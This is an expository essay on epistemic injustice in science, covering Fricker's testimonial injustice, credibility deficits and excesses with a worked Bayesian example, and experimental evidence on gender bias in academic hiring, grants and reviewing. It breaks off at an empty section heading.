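# Epistemic injustice in science and its cost to the quality of research

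## Testimony, credibility and the stages of research

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, an inquirer or a source of information. ("Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge".) The best-known account is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing*, which describes two main forms. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves, as when a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because he is black. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot explain it to others, because society unfairly kept their group from shaping the concepts they need.

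Such wrongs may also harm scientific research, since a scientist who ignores someone with useful information may produce worse science. This is plausible but needs evidence, because a wrong done to a person may not affect the science, and science can also go badly for other reasons.

### Where the term comes from

Fricker was writing about testimonial injustice by 1998, and explained the purpose of the idea in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017). Feminist philosophers in the 1990s were drawing on two traditions, Marxism and postmodernism. They took from Marxism the idea that some social positions give a truer view of society, along with sweeping abstractions about class. Postmodernist writers refused to separate truth from power. Fricker wanted to depend on neither tradition. If knowledge were nothing more than the power to count as knowing, a judgement that someone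 is ignorant could never be unjust. The concept of epistemic injustice therefore requires a distinction between how reliable people are and how reliable others take them to be.

Anna Julia Cooper made this complaint in 1892, long before it was called epistemic injustice. In *A Voice from the South*, she compared America's dispute over race to a trial in which lawyers for both sides had theorized about the black client with little understanding. "One important witness has not yet been heard from", she wrote, meaning the Black woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anna Julia Cooper* interprets the book as claiming that Black women have a distinctive position from which to observe an oppressive society. Cooper wanted them to have a fair hearing, partly because a verdict reached without their testimony would rest on poor evidence. Later writers sometimes separate the demand for fairness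 from the demand for better evidence. Cooper brought the same concern to historical research. According to May (2021), in *Anna Julia Cooper, Archival Absences, and Black Women's "muffled" Knowledge*, both this book and Cooper's 1925 dissertation on the French and Haitian revolutions drew on evidence that the prevailing frameworks left out.

McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, lists others who wrote about the same wrongs before Fricker's 2007 book. Patricia Hill Collins described how stock images of Black women lower their credibility. Michelle Cliff wrote about speechlessness under colonial rule, and Gayatri Spivak used the phrase "epistemic violence" for the silencing of colonized people. Critics have faulted Fricker for giving such work too little credit. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice*, finds this criticism partly fair but rejects the claim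 that Fricker only put catchy labels on what others had found, because Fricker made distinctive theoretical choices that one can accept or dispute. The field has since spread widely, and *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus, 2017) includes chapters on law, medicine, archaeology and science.

### Discriminatory and distributive injustice

Philosophers call it distributive epistemic injustice when someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education, information or expert advice. A girl whose village has no school suffers this injustice, though nobody has doubted her word. In discriminatory epistemic injustice, others treat a person as less of a knower, or the person has an unfair disadvantage in making their experience understood.

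In her 2007 book, Fricker set aside questions of distribution because she thought it largely incidental that the scarce good was knowledge rather than housing or health care. David Coady objected in 2010, and Fricker conceded the point. She adopted the labels "distributive" and "discriminatory" epistemic injustice, but warned that the two are not sharply divided, since unfair distribution often causes discrimination or results from it. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* describes a growing interest in the distributive kind, based on the argument that a theory built around prejudice cannot determine how to share epistemic resources and opportunities fairly.

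In science, funding and credibility can reinforce each other. In *Epistemic Injustice and Scientific Knowledge Distribution*, Bai describes one way this happens. A well-funded project becomes better known, and people believe it more because they have heard of it, which helps it win more funding. Groups whose problems are less prominent go without the knowledge they need.

### Why science runs on testimony

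Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case in which one person tells another something and the other may take their word for it, and courtroom testimony is only a small part of this. Scientists depend on testimony far more than the image of the lone experimenter suggests.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, made the point with a particle physics paper that had 99 authors. The experiments cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 that mattered. No single person could have done all this, and many of the paper's authors would not have known how a given number in it was produced. The experimenters could not have made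 the theoretical revisions that their results might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine.

Hardwig admits that this is an extreme case, but ordinary research involves the same dependence. Scientists repeat one another's experiments only if a result is important and looks suspicious, and Hardwig observes that most of the footnotes in a scholarly article are appeals to authority. In such an appeal, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. B has at most checked A's credibility, so if B misjudges A, B can fail to learn what A knows.

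Much of the testimony in research comes from people who are not listed as authors. Patients in a drug trial tell a nurse when their pain began. A field assistant writes down how many birds landed on a beach. A reviewer tells an editor that the statistics are sound. The scientist who leads the study may have witnessed none of this, and the quality of the published figures depends on the quality of the reports they are based on.

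Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects the view of many philosophers that science must be built on trust. In Machery's sense, trusting a colleague means assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, while relying on them means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies in this way on a hitter who misses more often than he hits. Scientists could act on a collaborator's result in the same way, while suspending judgement about whether it is right. Science may well need less trust as a result, but scientists would still have to judge one another. Machery considers reliance sensible only if the cues a scientist uses to choose whom to rely on indicate competence and honest effort. Accent and skin colour are poor cues of either.

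### Judging whom to believe

Hearers judge whether a speaker is sincere and competent. They seldom know enough about a stranger to judge this individually, so they rely on generalizations about kinds of people, such as that family doctors know about rashes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* follows Fricker in treating such generalizations as unavoidable and, when reliable, desirable. They become a problem when prejudice shapes them. A speaker has a credibility deficit when hearers believe them less than the evidence of their reliability warrants, and a credibility excess when hearers believe them more than it warrants.

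People who cannot assess a scientific claim mostly assess whoever is making it, a point that *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists? (2024)* takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Hardwig thought that bias and bad faith matter less among scientists, because peers can test each other's arguments and detect both. But he also held that experts are constantly in the layman's position within their own field, and the 99 physicists could not check most of what their colleagues told them. Peer testing protects scientists only when a claim can be checked and someone checks it. Otherwise, researchers rely on degrees, employers and reputations, and any prejudice in those will affect whom they believe.

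### Six stages at which people can drop out

Bai, building on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work, divides the making of public knowledge into producing, certifying and spreading it. Dividing the process into more stages makes it easier to see where a person drops out.

Research starts with choosing a question. According to Bai, scientists and funders mostly make this choice, and the interests of poor people and minorities tend to be neglected. Bai also sees a danger in giving the public more say, since people who know little about a field may reject important work that looks useless.

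The question then needs funding. Bai compares a proposed Chinese supercollider, a machine for high-energy physics that would cost at least $20 billion, with pneumoconiosis, a deadly lung disease caused by inhaling dust that afflicts about six million people from poor and remote parts of China. Bai supposes that the collider will have a better chance of funding because the physics is famous and the disease is obscure. The comparison is thin evidence, because Bai's case for the disease's obscurity rests partly on asking a few colleagues, the government had not decided whether to build the collider, and officials might favour one project over another for reasons unrelated to whom they believe.

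Researchers can exclude people from the evidence without doubting their word, by never asking them. Fricker borrows an example from Anderson in which officials have not updated a list of expert witnesses for years, so the courts keep calling the same white men and never hear from other qualified people. A research team can unintentionally exclude people in the same way if it recruits volunteers only from its usual clinic or interviews only the head of each household.

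The next stage is interpretation. The physicists in Hardwig's example met to argue about how to analyse and present their data, and at any such meeting only some people's objections get an answer. Interpretation also depends on the concepts available. If a questionnaire has no category for what a respondent went through, the answer will be recorded under the wrong heading or not at all.

At review, referees and editors decide what a journal will print. McWilliams retells an example from Fricker's 2007 book in which referees are prejudiced against a certain research method, so authors who use it get less credit than their results merit. This prejudice may hardly affect the authors' lives outside the journal, whereas prejudice about an author's race or sex affects them in other parts of life too.

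The last stage is uptake, when other researchers read a published finding, cite it and build on it, and doctors, engineers or officials use it. A paper can get through every earlier stage and still fail at this one.

Losses at the early stages are hard to detect afterwards. An editor can count the manuscripts that a journal rejected, but there are no manuscripts from studies that were never funded or transcripts from people who were never interviewed.

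### Four senses of research quality

Research can be worse in several respects, and people arguing about exclusion can easily shift from one to another. The most familiar is the accuracy of accepted claims, meaning how much of what a field accepts is true or nearly true. Another is breadth of questions, the range of things that researchers investigate. Every published result about a disease could be correct even if nobody had studied how it affects women. A third is completeness of evidence, which depends on whether researchers gathered and weighed the relevant observations, including those that count against their conclusion. The fourth is usefulness to the people the results affect. A correct rainfall forecast does little for farmers if it reaches them after planting.

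A field can do well on one of these and badly on another. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity over Newton's theory of gravity. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, accepts John Earman and Clark Glymour's argument that Eddington discarded eighteen photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the full set would have favoured Newton. Daniel Kennefick disputes this, arguing that there was a sound reason to exclude the plates and that Frank Dyson, who had no bias towards Einstein, made the Brazilian calculations. If Earman and Glymour are right, the public learned a true theory from incomplete evidence. Miller adds that a *New York Times* reader could not have known this, because the headline would have been the same had the experiment gone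 perfectly.

### Three questions for any case

Three questions keep the wrong to a person apart from the damage to the research:

1. Did anyone unfairly discount or exclude someone?
2. Did this change what researchers studied or what they accepted?
3. Was the research worse for it, in any of the four senses?

In a hypothetical case, a team of ecologists wants to know where a river fish spawns. Rosa, a local fisher paid to run their boat, tells the lead scientist that the fish use a side channel in early spring. She has watched the river for years and deserves a hearing. The lead scientist ignores her, assuming that people without degrees do not notice such things. The consequences depend on how the story continues. The rows of the table continue it in different ways, and the last row also changes the beginning.

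| How the story goes on | Unfairly discounted? | Changed the study? | Research worse for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa is right, and nobody else looks in the channel | Yes | Yes | Yes: the map of spawning sites has a hole in it |
| Rosa is right, and the team's routine survey finds the eggs anyway | Yes | No | No |
| Rosa is honestly mistaken, and the team leaves out a claim it would otherwise have printed | Yes | Yes | Not in accuracy |
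| The lead scientist believes Rosa, but a flood wrecks the channel before anyone can look | No | No | The research is worse, but because of the flood |

McGlynn describes cases like the one in which Rosa is mistaken. A speaker with misleading evidence says something false in good faith, and the audience dismisses it out of prejudice, with no independent reason for doubt. The speaker still gets less credibility than she deserves. The ecologists' prejudice makes their paper more accurate than it would have been if they had taken Rosa at her word, but only by luck. They never looked in the channel, so their evidence is less complete than it would have been if they had taken her seriously enough to check.

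## Testimonial injustice: when prejudice lowers credibility

The scientist who ignored Rosa because she had no degree did her a testimonial injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) defines the central case as an "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit", which means that a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity.

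Testimonial injustice can occur only when someone tells a hearer something. Writing counts as telling, so a referee can commit this injustice against an author, as a jury can against a witness.

The speaker must then have a credibility deficit. Fricker considers it obvious that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth, and she measures the deficit against this rule. The deficit need not be large. Fricker doubts that prejudice often makes people reject a plainly believable statement. More often it lowers the speaker's credibility somewhat, which is sometimes enough to stop the hearer from accepting a statement they would otherwise have believed.

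The deficit must also come from prejudice about the speaker's social identity, such as their race, sex or class. According to Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker is most interested in prejudice that works through stereotypes. She means widely held, disparaging associations between a group and some trait, which people maintain against the evidence because of a morally bad feeling about the group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example that Fricker took from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor at abstract thought, and nothing he sees there counts against it. His belief is false, but he is not irrational. If he still believes it at university, after studying beside women who are very good at abstract thought, he is prejudiced.

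Fricker calls a testimonial injustice systematic if the prejudice behind it follows the person into other parts of life, and incidental if it does not. At one conference dominated by research scientists, most delegates looked down on the few philosophers of science as out of touch. This was an identity prejudice, but it mattered little outside the conference. Fricker does not regard incidental injustices as trivial, since repeated ones can ruin a career that someone lives for.

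### Tom Robinson's trial

Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a black man named Tom Robinson is on trial for raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. Whoever beat her led with the left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. She had tried to kiss him, and he had run away. The all-white jury still convicts him.

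Prejudice leaves Robinson with almost nothing he can safely say. If he says that Ewell tried to kiss him, the jurors will see a presumptuous liar, and if he does not, they are even more likely to convict. When the prosecutor asks why he did chores for her without pay, he answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. This should have counted in his favour, but it hurts his case badly, because the white people in the courtroom cannot tolerate a black man pitying a white woman and trust him less for it.

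The case meets all of Fricker's conditions. Robinson testifies, and stereotypes about black men lead the jurors to believe him far less than the evidence warrants. The injustice is systematic because the same prejudice obstructs him everywhere else in his life.

This depends on the jurors really thinking that Robinson is guilty. Fricker insists that they do, noting that his lawyer, Atticus Finch, begs them to believe him. De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, finds another reading reasonable, in which the jurors knew that Robinson was innocent and convicted him to protect the real attacker. They would then have done him a terrible wrong without misjudging his credibility. In research, an editor who receives a hostile review may likewise be unable to tell whether the referee disbelieved the author or only wanted to stop a rival.

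### Mistakes, distrust and lack of expertise

Many credibility deficits are honest mistakes. In one of Fricker's examples, a philosopher looks up an academic online and assumes he is a medic because he is listed under medical sciences. He is actually an ethicist employed by a medical department, but when he criticizes a theory in ethics, her own field, she gives his opinion little weight. Fricker does not count this as testimonial injustice, and would not even if the philosopher had searched carelessly. A careless search is a failure of reasoning, but Fricker reserves the term for misjudgements that are also morally bad.

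Justified distrust creates no credibility deficit, because the hearer gives the speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports. If a technician has misread the same instrument three times this month, colleagues who check the fourth reading are treating the technician fairly. The same is true when a speaker lacks expertise. The ecologists should take Rosa seriously about where the fish spawn, but they would have no reason to defer to her about the fish's genome. If an unfair school system kept her from training in genetics, that would be a distributive injustice, and believing her about genomes would not correct it.

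Maitra thinks Fricker's definition is still too broad. In her example, Zara has too little time to read all the news and deletes any article by a supporter of the Tea Party, a right-wing American protest movement. She knows little about its supporters beyond some offensive placards, and deleting their articles keeps her from seeing evidence that might change her mind. One day she deletes an article by a writer who is trustworthy on his subject. This seems to fit the definition, but Maitra thinks Zara did not wrong the writer, because she did not owe him a fair assessment. Jurors do owe a witness a fair assessment, because they agreed to weigh the evidence.

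Referees and the leaders of research teams resemble the jurors, because they have agreed to judge other people's reports. A scientist skimming a hundred abstracts is more like Zara. But if most scientists skim with the same prejudice, good work will go unread, even though no individual reader had an obligation to its author.

### What the hearer loses

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to quantify a hearer's loss. In the theorem's simplest form, the hearer multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker would be to affirm the claim if it were true than if it were false.

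Suppose a hearer thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A speaker then affirms it, and the evidence about her shows that she affirms such claims nine times as often when they are true as when they are false. The odds should rise to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. If prejudice leads the hearer to put that ratio at only 1.5, the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

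In the table's example, the speaker says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and no to the rest. The prejudiced hearer treats these figures as 60% and 40%.

| | Fair hearer | Prejudiced hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she speaks | 20% | 20% |
| Probability if she says yes | 69% | 27% |
| Probability if she says no | 3% | 14% |

The prejudiced hearer also learns less from the speaker's denials. Of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false. The speaker would say yes to 18 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. A fair hearer who accepts whatever seems more likely than not would accept all 26. This hearer would make 10 mistakes, accepting 8 false claims and missing 2 true ones. The prejudiced hearer would accept nothing and miss all 20 true claims. Discounting the speaker doubles the number of mistakes, even though the hearer listens every time and applies Bayes'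 theorem correctly.

More testimony can make up for the discount, but it would take six independent speakers, each discounted to 1.5, to move the prejudiced hearer as far as one speaker should have.

Sometimes the hearer would accept the claim with or without the discount. If the hearer had started at 60% confidence, the speaker's yes should have raised this to 93%, and the discounted yes would still have raised it to 69%. Even so, the hearer would have treated the speaker as less reliable than she is. The arithmetic also does not show whether a discount is unjust, because the discounted figure of 1.5 would be right for a speaker with a poor record.

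### Stereotypes that are statistically accurate

A hearer's low opinion of a speaker may rest on a true generalization. Smith (2025), in *Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice*, discusses an example from the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot. In a society that has kept women out of science, women may be less likely than men to have scientific expertise. People who have noticed this may then give a female scientist less credibility than her male colleagues. Puddifoot argues that such hearers need not be prejudiced, since their belief fits the facts and they would change it if the facts changed. If so, Fricker's definition excludes the case, although the scientist loses as much as she would have to prejudice.

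Smith replies that prejudice can enter when people apply a stereotype, even if the stereotype is accurate. The woman's colleagues know she works in science, so the relevant comparison is with other scientists. Suppose 2% of women and 4% of men have the relevant expertise, but nearly everyone hired for the job has it. Once colleagues know she has the job, they learn almost nothing about her expertise from her sex. If they overlook this, the reason may be the same prejudice that kept other women out of science. Smith contrasts them with a journalist who has fifteen minutes to find quotes from football fans and approaches a group of men, because men are more likely to have been at the match. He would have willingly quoted any woman who came up to him. Maitra adds that even a true stereotype can be prejudicial, if the person who holds it would have kept it had the evidence been different.

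Many false stereotypes may involve no ill will. De Bruin illustrates this with economists' research on the belief that people in Florida are elderly. Only 17% of Floridians are 65 or older, and about 32% are between 20 and 44. But the share of older people is higher than the national 13%, and people tend to remember what distinguishes a group from others. De Bruin suspects that such mental shortcuts explain more credibility deficits than hostility does, and would not count deficits caused by shortcuts as testimonial injustice in the strict sense. A research team that discounts a colleague still misses the same information, whether it does so out of contempt or haste.

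Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton described how American unions in the 1930s excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which pushed those workers into strikebreaking. Critics question the example because the unions might have excluded them anyway. De Bruin argues that credibility can work the same way. If senior colleagues never trust a young researcher with difficult measurements, she may never become good at them, and their low opinion of her will then be correct. By Fricker's rule, she then has no credibility deficit. De Bruin proposes calling this self-fulfilling testimonial injustice, which extends the concept to hearers whose present judgement is right.

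### Believing some people too much

In 1998 Fricker treated credibility excess as an injustice too, but by 2007 she had rejected that view. She argued that being believed too much is usually an advantage and doesn't insult the speaker, and that credibility is not scarce in the way money is, so hearers don't have to work out how to share it. She allowed one exception, for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone flatters from childhood until he becomes too arrogant to learn from criticism. In his case, she thought the excess credibility wronged him as a knower over the years, even though no single instance did.

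The philosopher José Medina objects that credibility is often comparative. Robinson's jurors also believed his white accusers too readily, which helped to convict him. Suppose a hearer starts at 50% on a claim, and two equally reliable, independent speakers each deserve a likelihood ratio of 4. One says the claim is true and the other says it is false, so the hearer should stay at 50%. If the hearer gives the first speaker the 4 she deserves but gives the second 16, the probability falls to 20%. The hearer now doubts the first speaker's claim, even though she has suffered no credibility deficit by Fricker's measure. In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), Jennifer Lackey argues more generally that a hearer can match credibility to the evidence and still commit a testimonial injustice.

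Emmalon Davis goes further and argues that excess credibility can wrong the person who receives it. Classmates may treat an Asian American student as an authority on mathematics because of a flattering stereotype. The student then has to live up to it, and any mistake is more embarrassing. Davis thinks the classmates also wrong the student immediately, by treating the student as interchangeable with any other member of the group. This challenges Fricker more directly than Medina's point does, since Fricker could accept that an accuser's excess credibility harms Robinson and still deny that it wrongs the accuser.

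In *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, Luzzi argues that a hearer can give a speaker exactly the credibility she deserves and still do her a testimonial injustice. One can imagine a hearer who trusts a speaker less because of her accent and more, by the same amount, because she attended a famous university. The two errors cancel out, so the hearer learns what she has to say but remains prejudiced against her accent.

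### People who are never asked, and people who hold back

Fricker's definition begins with someone speaking, but prejudice can deny a person the chance to speak. Paciscopi notes in *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory* that Fricker calls this "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice. The definition can cover this case if the hearer has already decided, out of prejudice, that the person's answer would not be worth having. No study can question everyone, so one test for prejudice is whether the researchers would have asked someone from a different group who was just as well placed to know.

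Kristie Dotson describes two further kinds of silencing. In testimonial quieting, an audience fails to recognize a speaker as someone who could know anything, so it does not treat what she says as information. In testimonial smothering, the speaker cuts her own testimony down to what her audience seems able to understand. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, write that she does this because there is a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply what she says. They also class smothering as a form of paternalism, because she limits what her hearers can find out, for their benefit, without consulting them.

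Dotson blames both on a harmful ignorance in the audience, which need not involve hostility to the speaker. In research, people who hold back leave gaps that look like ordinary data. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who do not tell doctors and nurses about violence at home. A researcher who later counts cases from medical records will find no sign that these patients had anything to report. The records also cannot show why a patient kept quiet, and health researchers have identified many barriers to disclosure, so it would be a mistake to attribute every silence to smothering.

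Luzzi lists other proposals to widen the concept. Christopher Hookway argued that people can suffer testimonial injustice when they ask questions or propose hypotheses, as well as when they assert something. This would cover a student whose good question is ignored in a seminar, even though she has not claimed to know anything.

### What kind of wrong it is

People who are not believed may lose a job, a court case or confidence in their own judgement. Fricker calls these secondary harms, because they follow only in some cases. She thinks the primary harm, present in every testimonial injustice, is that the hearer undermines the speaker's capacity to give knowledge to others. She connects this capacity with reason, and so with being fully human.

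Fricker describes the primary harm as a kind of objectification. An informant tells people things, while a mere source of information is something they learn from by observation, as when they count a felled tree's rings to find its age. On her account, a prejudiced hearer demotes the speaker from informant to source. Using a person as a source is sometimes fine, as when a host sees a guest's wet umbrella and concludes that it is raining. It becomes wrong when prejudice stops the hearer from also treating the person as an informant.

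Robinson's own case fits this badly, because the jurors think he knows what happened and is lying about it, which a tree cannot do. Medina points out that a hearer can also use someone as an informant while ignoring that person's own questions, as when an investigator interviews villagers but never asks what they would like to find out.

Gaile Pohlhaus concludes that the victim is treated as an "other" rather than as an object. Hearers recognize that she can do some kinds of intellectual work, but they do not accept that her experience could add to their picture of the world. Pohlhaus thinks this explains why prejudiced people believe someone on some topics and not on others. White people in Robinson's town would believe him about everyday matters, but not when what he says would force them to see beyond the world they have a stake in.

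McGlynn agrees with these critics that Fricker's comparison with inert objects fails, but wants to keep the idea of objectification. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing. Denying their agency is only one; others include using them as a tool, treating them as interchangeable, and treating them as something one may break into. The student in Davis's example is treated as interchangeable, while a person manipulated into distrusting her own memory is treated as something to break into. McGlynn also thinks that ordinary prejudice explains Pohlhaus's observation about topics. The jurors' stereotype concerns black men and white women, so it has little bearing on whether they would believe Robinson about the weather. McGlynn accepts that a full account of the harms may need both ideas.

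McGlynn's version handles more of the cases, but it is less unified than Fricker wanted because it lists seven ways to objectify someone. Which account is right matters little for judging research, since none of them measures what the hearer fails to learn.

Other critics question whether the wrong is epistemic at all. Gloria Origgi and Serena Ciranna point out that a speaker who knows the truth still knows it after others disbelieve her, while the prejudiced hearer ends up with less information. In their view, the speaker has suffered a moral or social wrong rather than an epistemic one.

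Fricker can reply that giving knowledge is as much a part of being a knower as having it. Almagro Holgado, Navarro Laespada and de Pinedo García (2021) offer a stronger answer in *Is Testimonial Injustice Epistemic?* They argue that knowing something partly means having a status that other people grant, so a community that persistently refuses to treat someone as a giver of knowledge also damages her as a possessor of it. She loses the challenges and corrections that help people improve their beliefs, and she cannot take up roles in which others would rely on her. They accept that being disbelieved once need not take away a person's knowledge.

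The practical losses they describe are real, but if knowledge depended on recognition, a whole community that refused to recognize a woman's knowledge would be right that she had none. Almagro Holgado and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing that recognition from part of a community may be enough. Fricker's simpler reply avoids it and is consistent with Origgi and Ciranna's observation that the hearer loses information.

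### Better hearers or better institutions

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer with this virtue notices when prejudice may be lowering a speaker's credibility and raises it to compensate. This usually takes deliberate reflection, including on how the hearer's own identity affects the conversation. Sometimes familiarity is enough, as when a listener gets to know a speaker and stops noticing their accent. Fricker expects even good hearers to achieve testimonial justice only partly.

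Knowing when to correct, and by how much, is difficult. Stereotypes can influence people who sincerely reject them, as in Fricker's example of a feminist who still reacts badly to female politicians. In the Bayesian example, a hearer whose first impression gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have to find out that the right figure is 9. Raising it to 3 would leave most of the deficit in place, and raising it to 30 would create an excess. A hearer who corrects for prejudice against a speaker may also remain prejudiced against what the speaker is saying, and reject it for that reason.

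Elizabeth Anderson argues that virtue is the wrong remedy for much testimonial injustice, as Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*. Hearers may do nothing wrong when they rely on signs of credibility such as a degree, but the result is unfair to groups that have little chance to get one. People also tend to favour their own group, and those who spend time together come to see things in the same way. These habits can be harmless in a single conversation, but in a segregated society together they leave whole groups unheard, and the people responsible may not notice. Anderson therefore wants to change institutions, especially by ending segregation.

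Under Fricker's remedy, a scientific referee would watch for their own prejudice against an unknown university. An institutional remedy might hide the university's name, so that the outcome no longer depended on the referee's self-knowledge, or give more people the chance to study at a well-known university. Whether either remedy is needed depends partly on how much evaluators in science discount people's work or word because of who they are, which experiments can test.

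Christman agrees with Anderson that institutions can make individual virtue more effective, but argues that individual virtue can also make institutions more effective. In his example, affirmative action in the United States worked less well because many white people did not share the reasons for it and so resented it. A rule may also lack legitimacy if the people living under it cannot accept it. Another objection is that integration is not always an improvement, since some groups may need their own spaces to work out what they think before facing a sceptical majority.

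Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, doubts that approaches inspired by Fricker suit mainly political struggles, in which groups seek recognition and control over how knowledge is produced. These groups may want a say in running an institution, which a kinder hearing from the people who already run it would not give them.

Fricker has moved closer to her critics' position. She had always said that institutions matter, though she treated individual ethics as primary. In a talk listed in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* programme, she credited Anderson with expanding the concept of testimonial injustice to cover structural cases as well as those between individuals. On this wider view, a university's rules for recognizing expertise could cause testimonial injustice even if no one applying them was prejudiced.

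## Whether evaluators in science discount people by identity

Scientists judge one another when they hire, referee papers and award grants. If women win fewer grants than men, reviewers may be discounting them, or the women may be more junior or work in fields with less money. Experimenters separate these explanations by giving evaluators identical materials under different names, assigned at random. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would allow, the names must have caused the difference.

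Experiments that vary the name on a CV are the cleanest test available, but they cover only part of scientific life. Evaluators usually rate an applicant's competence on paper, which affects how far they would believe her but is not a measure of belief itself. Unless a third group sees no name, a difference in ratings between two names also leaves open whether evaluators rated one applicant too low or the other too high. These experiments cannot measure who gets credit for an idea raised in a meeting, whom colleagues interrupt, or whom they consult before a study begins. They also miss everyone who gave up on science before reaching the stage being tested.

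### John and Jennifer

In the best-known of these experiments, *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) asked 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics at six American universities to assess a student who had applied for a junior job as a laboratory manager. The applicant was named John for 63 of them and Jennifer for 64. The student had two years of research experience and one co-authored paper. The researchers chose this good but not outstanding record because ambiguity leaves room for bias. The professors believed that the student was real and would receive their ratings as feedback.

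The professors rated John's competence at about 4.0 on average and Jennifer's at 3.3, on a seven-point scale. They offered him an average salary of $30,238 and her $26,508, and were more willing to hire and mentor him. Measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, these gaps ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen rating of John would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of Jennifer about 70% of the time.

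Female professors favoured John as much as male professors did. Both groups liked Jennifer more than John but thought her less competent, and this lower opinion of her competence statistically accounted for their reluctance to hire her. These results fit badly with the idea that prejudice requires ill will, and better with de Bruin's view that many credibility deficits come from mental shortcuts.

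In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants*, Honeycutt, Lewis, Careem and Jussim repeated the 2012 experiment with the same materials. It was a registered replication, meaning that they committed to a plan in advance. They ran three studies with professors from across science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at leading research universities. The studies included over 1,100 people in total, according to *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, a post on Jussim's blog Unsafe Science. The professors consistently favoured the woman, though by less than the 2012 group had favoured the man.

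The replication deserves more weight because it was larger and drew on more universities and fields. In another post, *Scientific Rigor versus Rigor Posturing*, Jussim criticizes the 2012 team for calling their sample representative when they had approached only 23 departments. They also defended its size by arguing that an unnecessarily large sample could produce a false positive, which gets the statistics backwards. But both results could be right for their own time and place. Attitudes may have changed after 2012, and some professors may have recognized the test, which had become famous.

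Results also vary by field. In *How gender and race stereotypes impact the advancement of scholars in STEM*, Eaton, Saunders and colleagues (2020) sent 251 physics and biology professors a CV for a postdoctoral post. The physicists rated male candidates as more competent and more hireable than female candidates with the same CV, but the biologists did not.

### A review by researchers who disagreed

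*Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (Ceci, Kahn and Williams, 2023) reviews research on American and other universities from 2000 to 2020. The three researchers had published opposing views and spent nearly five years on an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what the evidence shows. They looked only at tenure-track academics, who hold permanent posts or are on track for one. The figures in the table come from a summary of the same title by the Association for Psychological Science.

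| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Women who apply are generally more likely than comparable men to get the job in mathematical fields, and equally or slightly less likely in the life and social sciences |
| Grants | Roughly equal success across more than 2 million applications; women slightly ahead in the United States, men ahead in Europe and Canada |
| Journals | No significant difference in acceptance across 410,504 submissions |
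| Recommendation letters | No sign in nine studies that letters written for women after 2000 were shorter or more doubtful |
| Teaching ratings | Students rate women lower, although their students learn as much |
| Salary | Women earn 3.6% less after adjustment for rank, field, experience and other factors, against the 18% that people usually quote |

Equal acceptance rates would hide bias against women if their papers were better on average, and lower rates for women would suggest bias where there was none if their papers were worse. The review is more persuasive about journals because it also draws on experiments, in which papers by women got similar scores whether or not reviewers knew who had written them.

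The salary figure depends on which factors the analysis adjusts for. Comparing men and women of the same rank is reasonable if promotion is fair, but if bias delayed women's promotion, the comparison would hide part of its effect on pay. Teaching ratings come from students, so they are weak evidence of how scientists treat one another's claims, though they can still damage a scientist's career. In one American experiment, students rated women lower than men for giving the same lecture, but a larger Swedish study did not find this.

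### How far the hiring evidence goes

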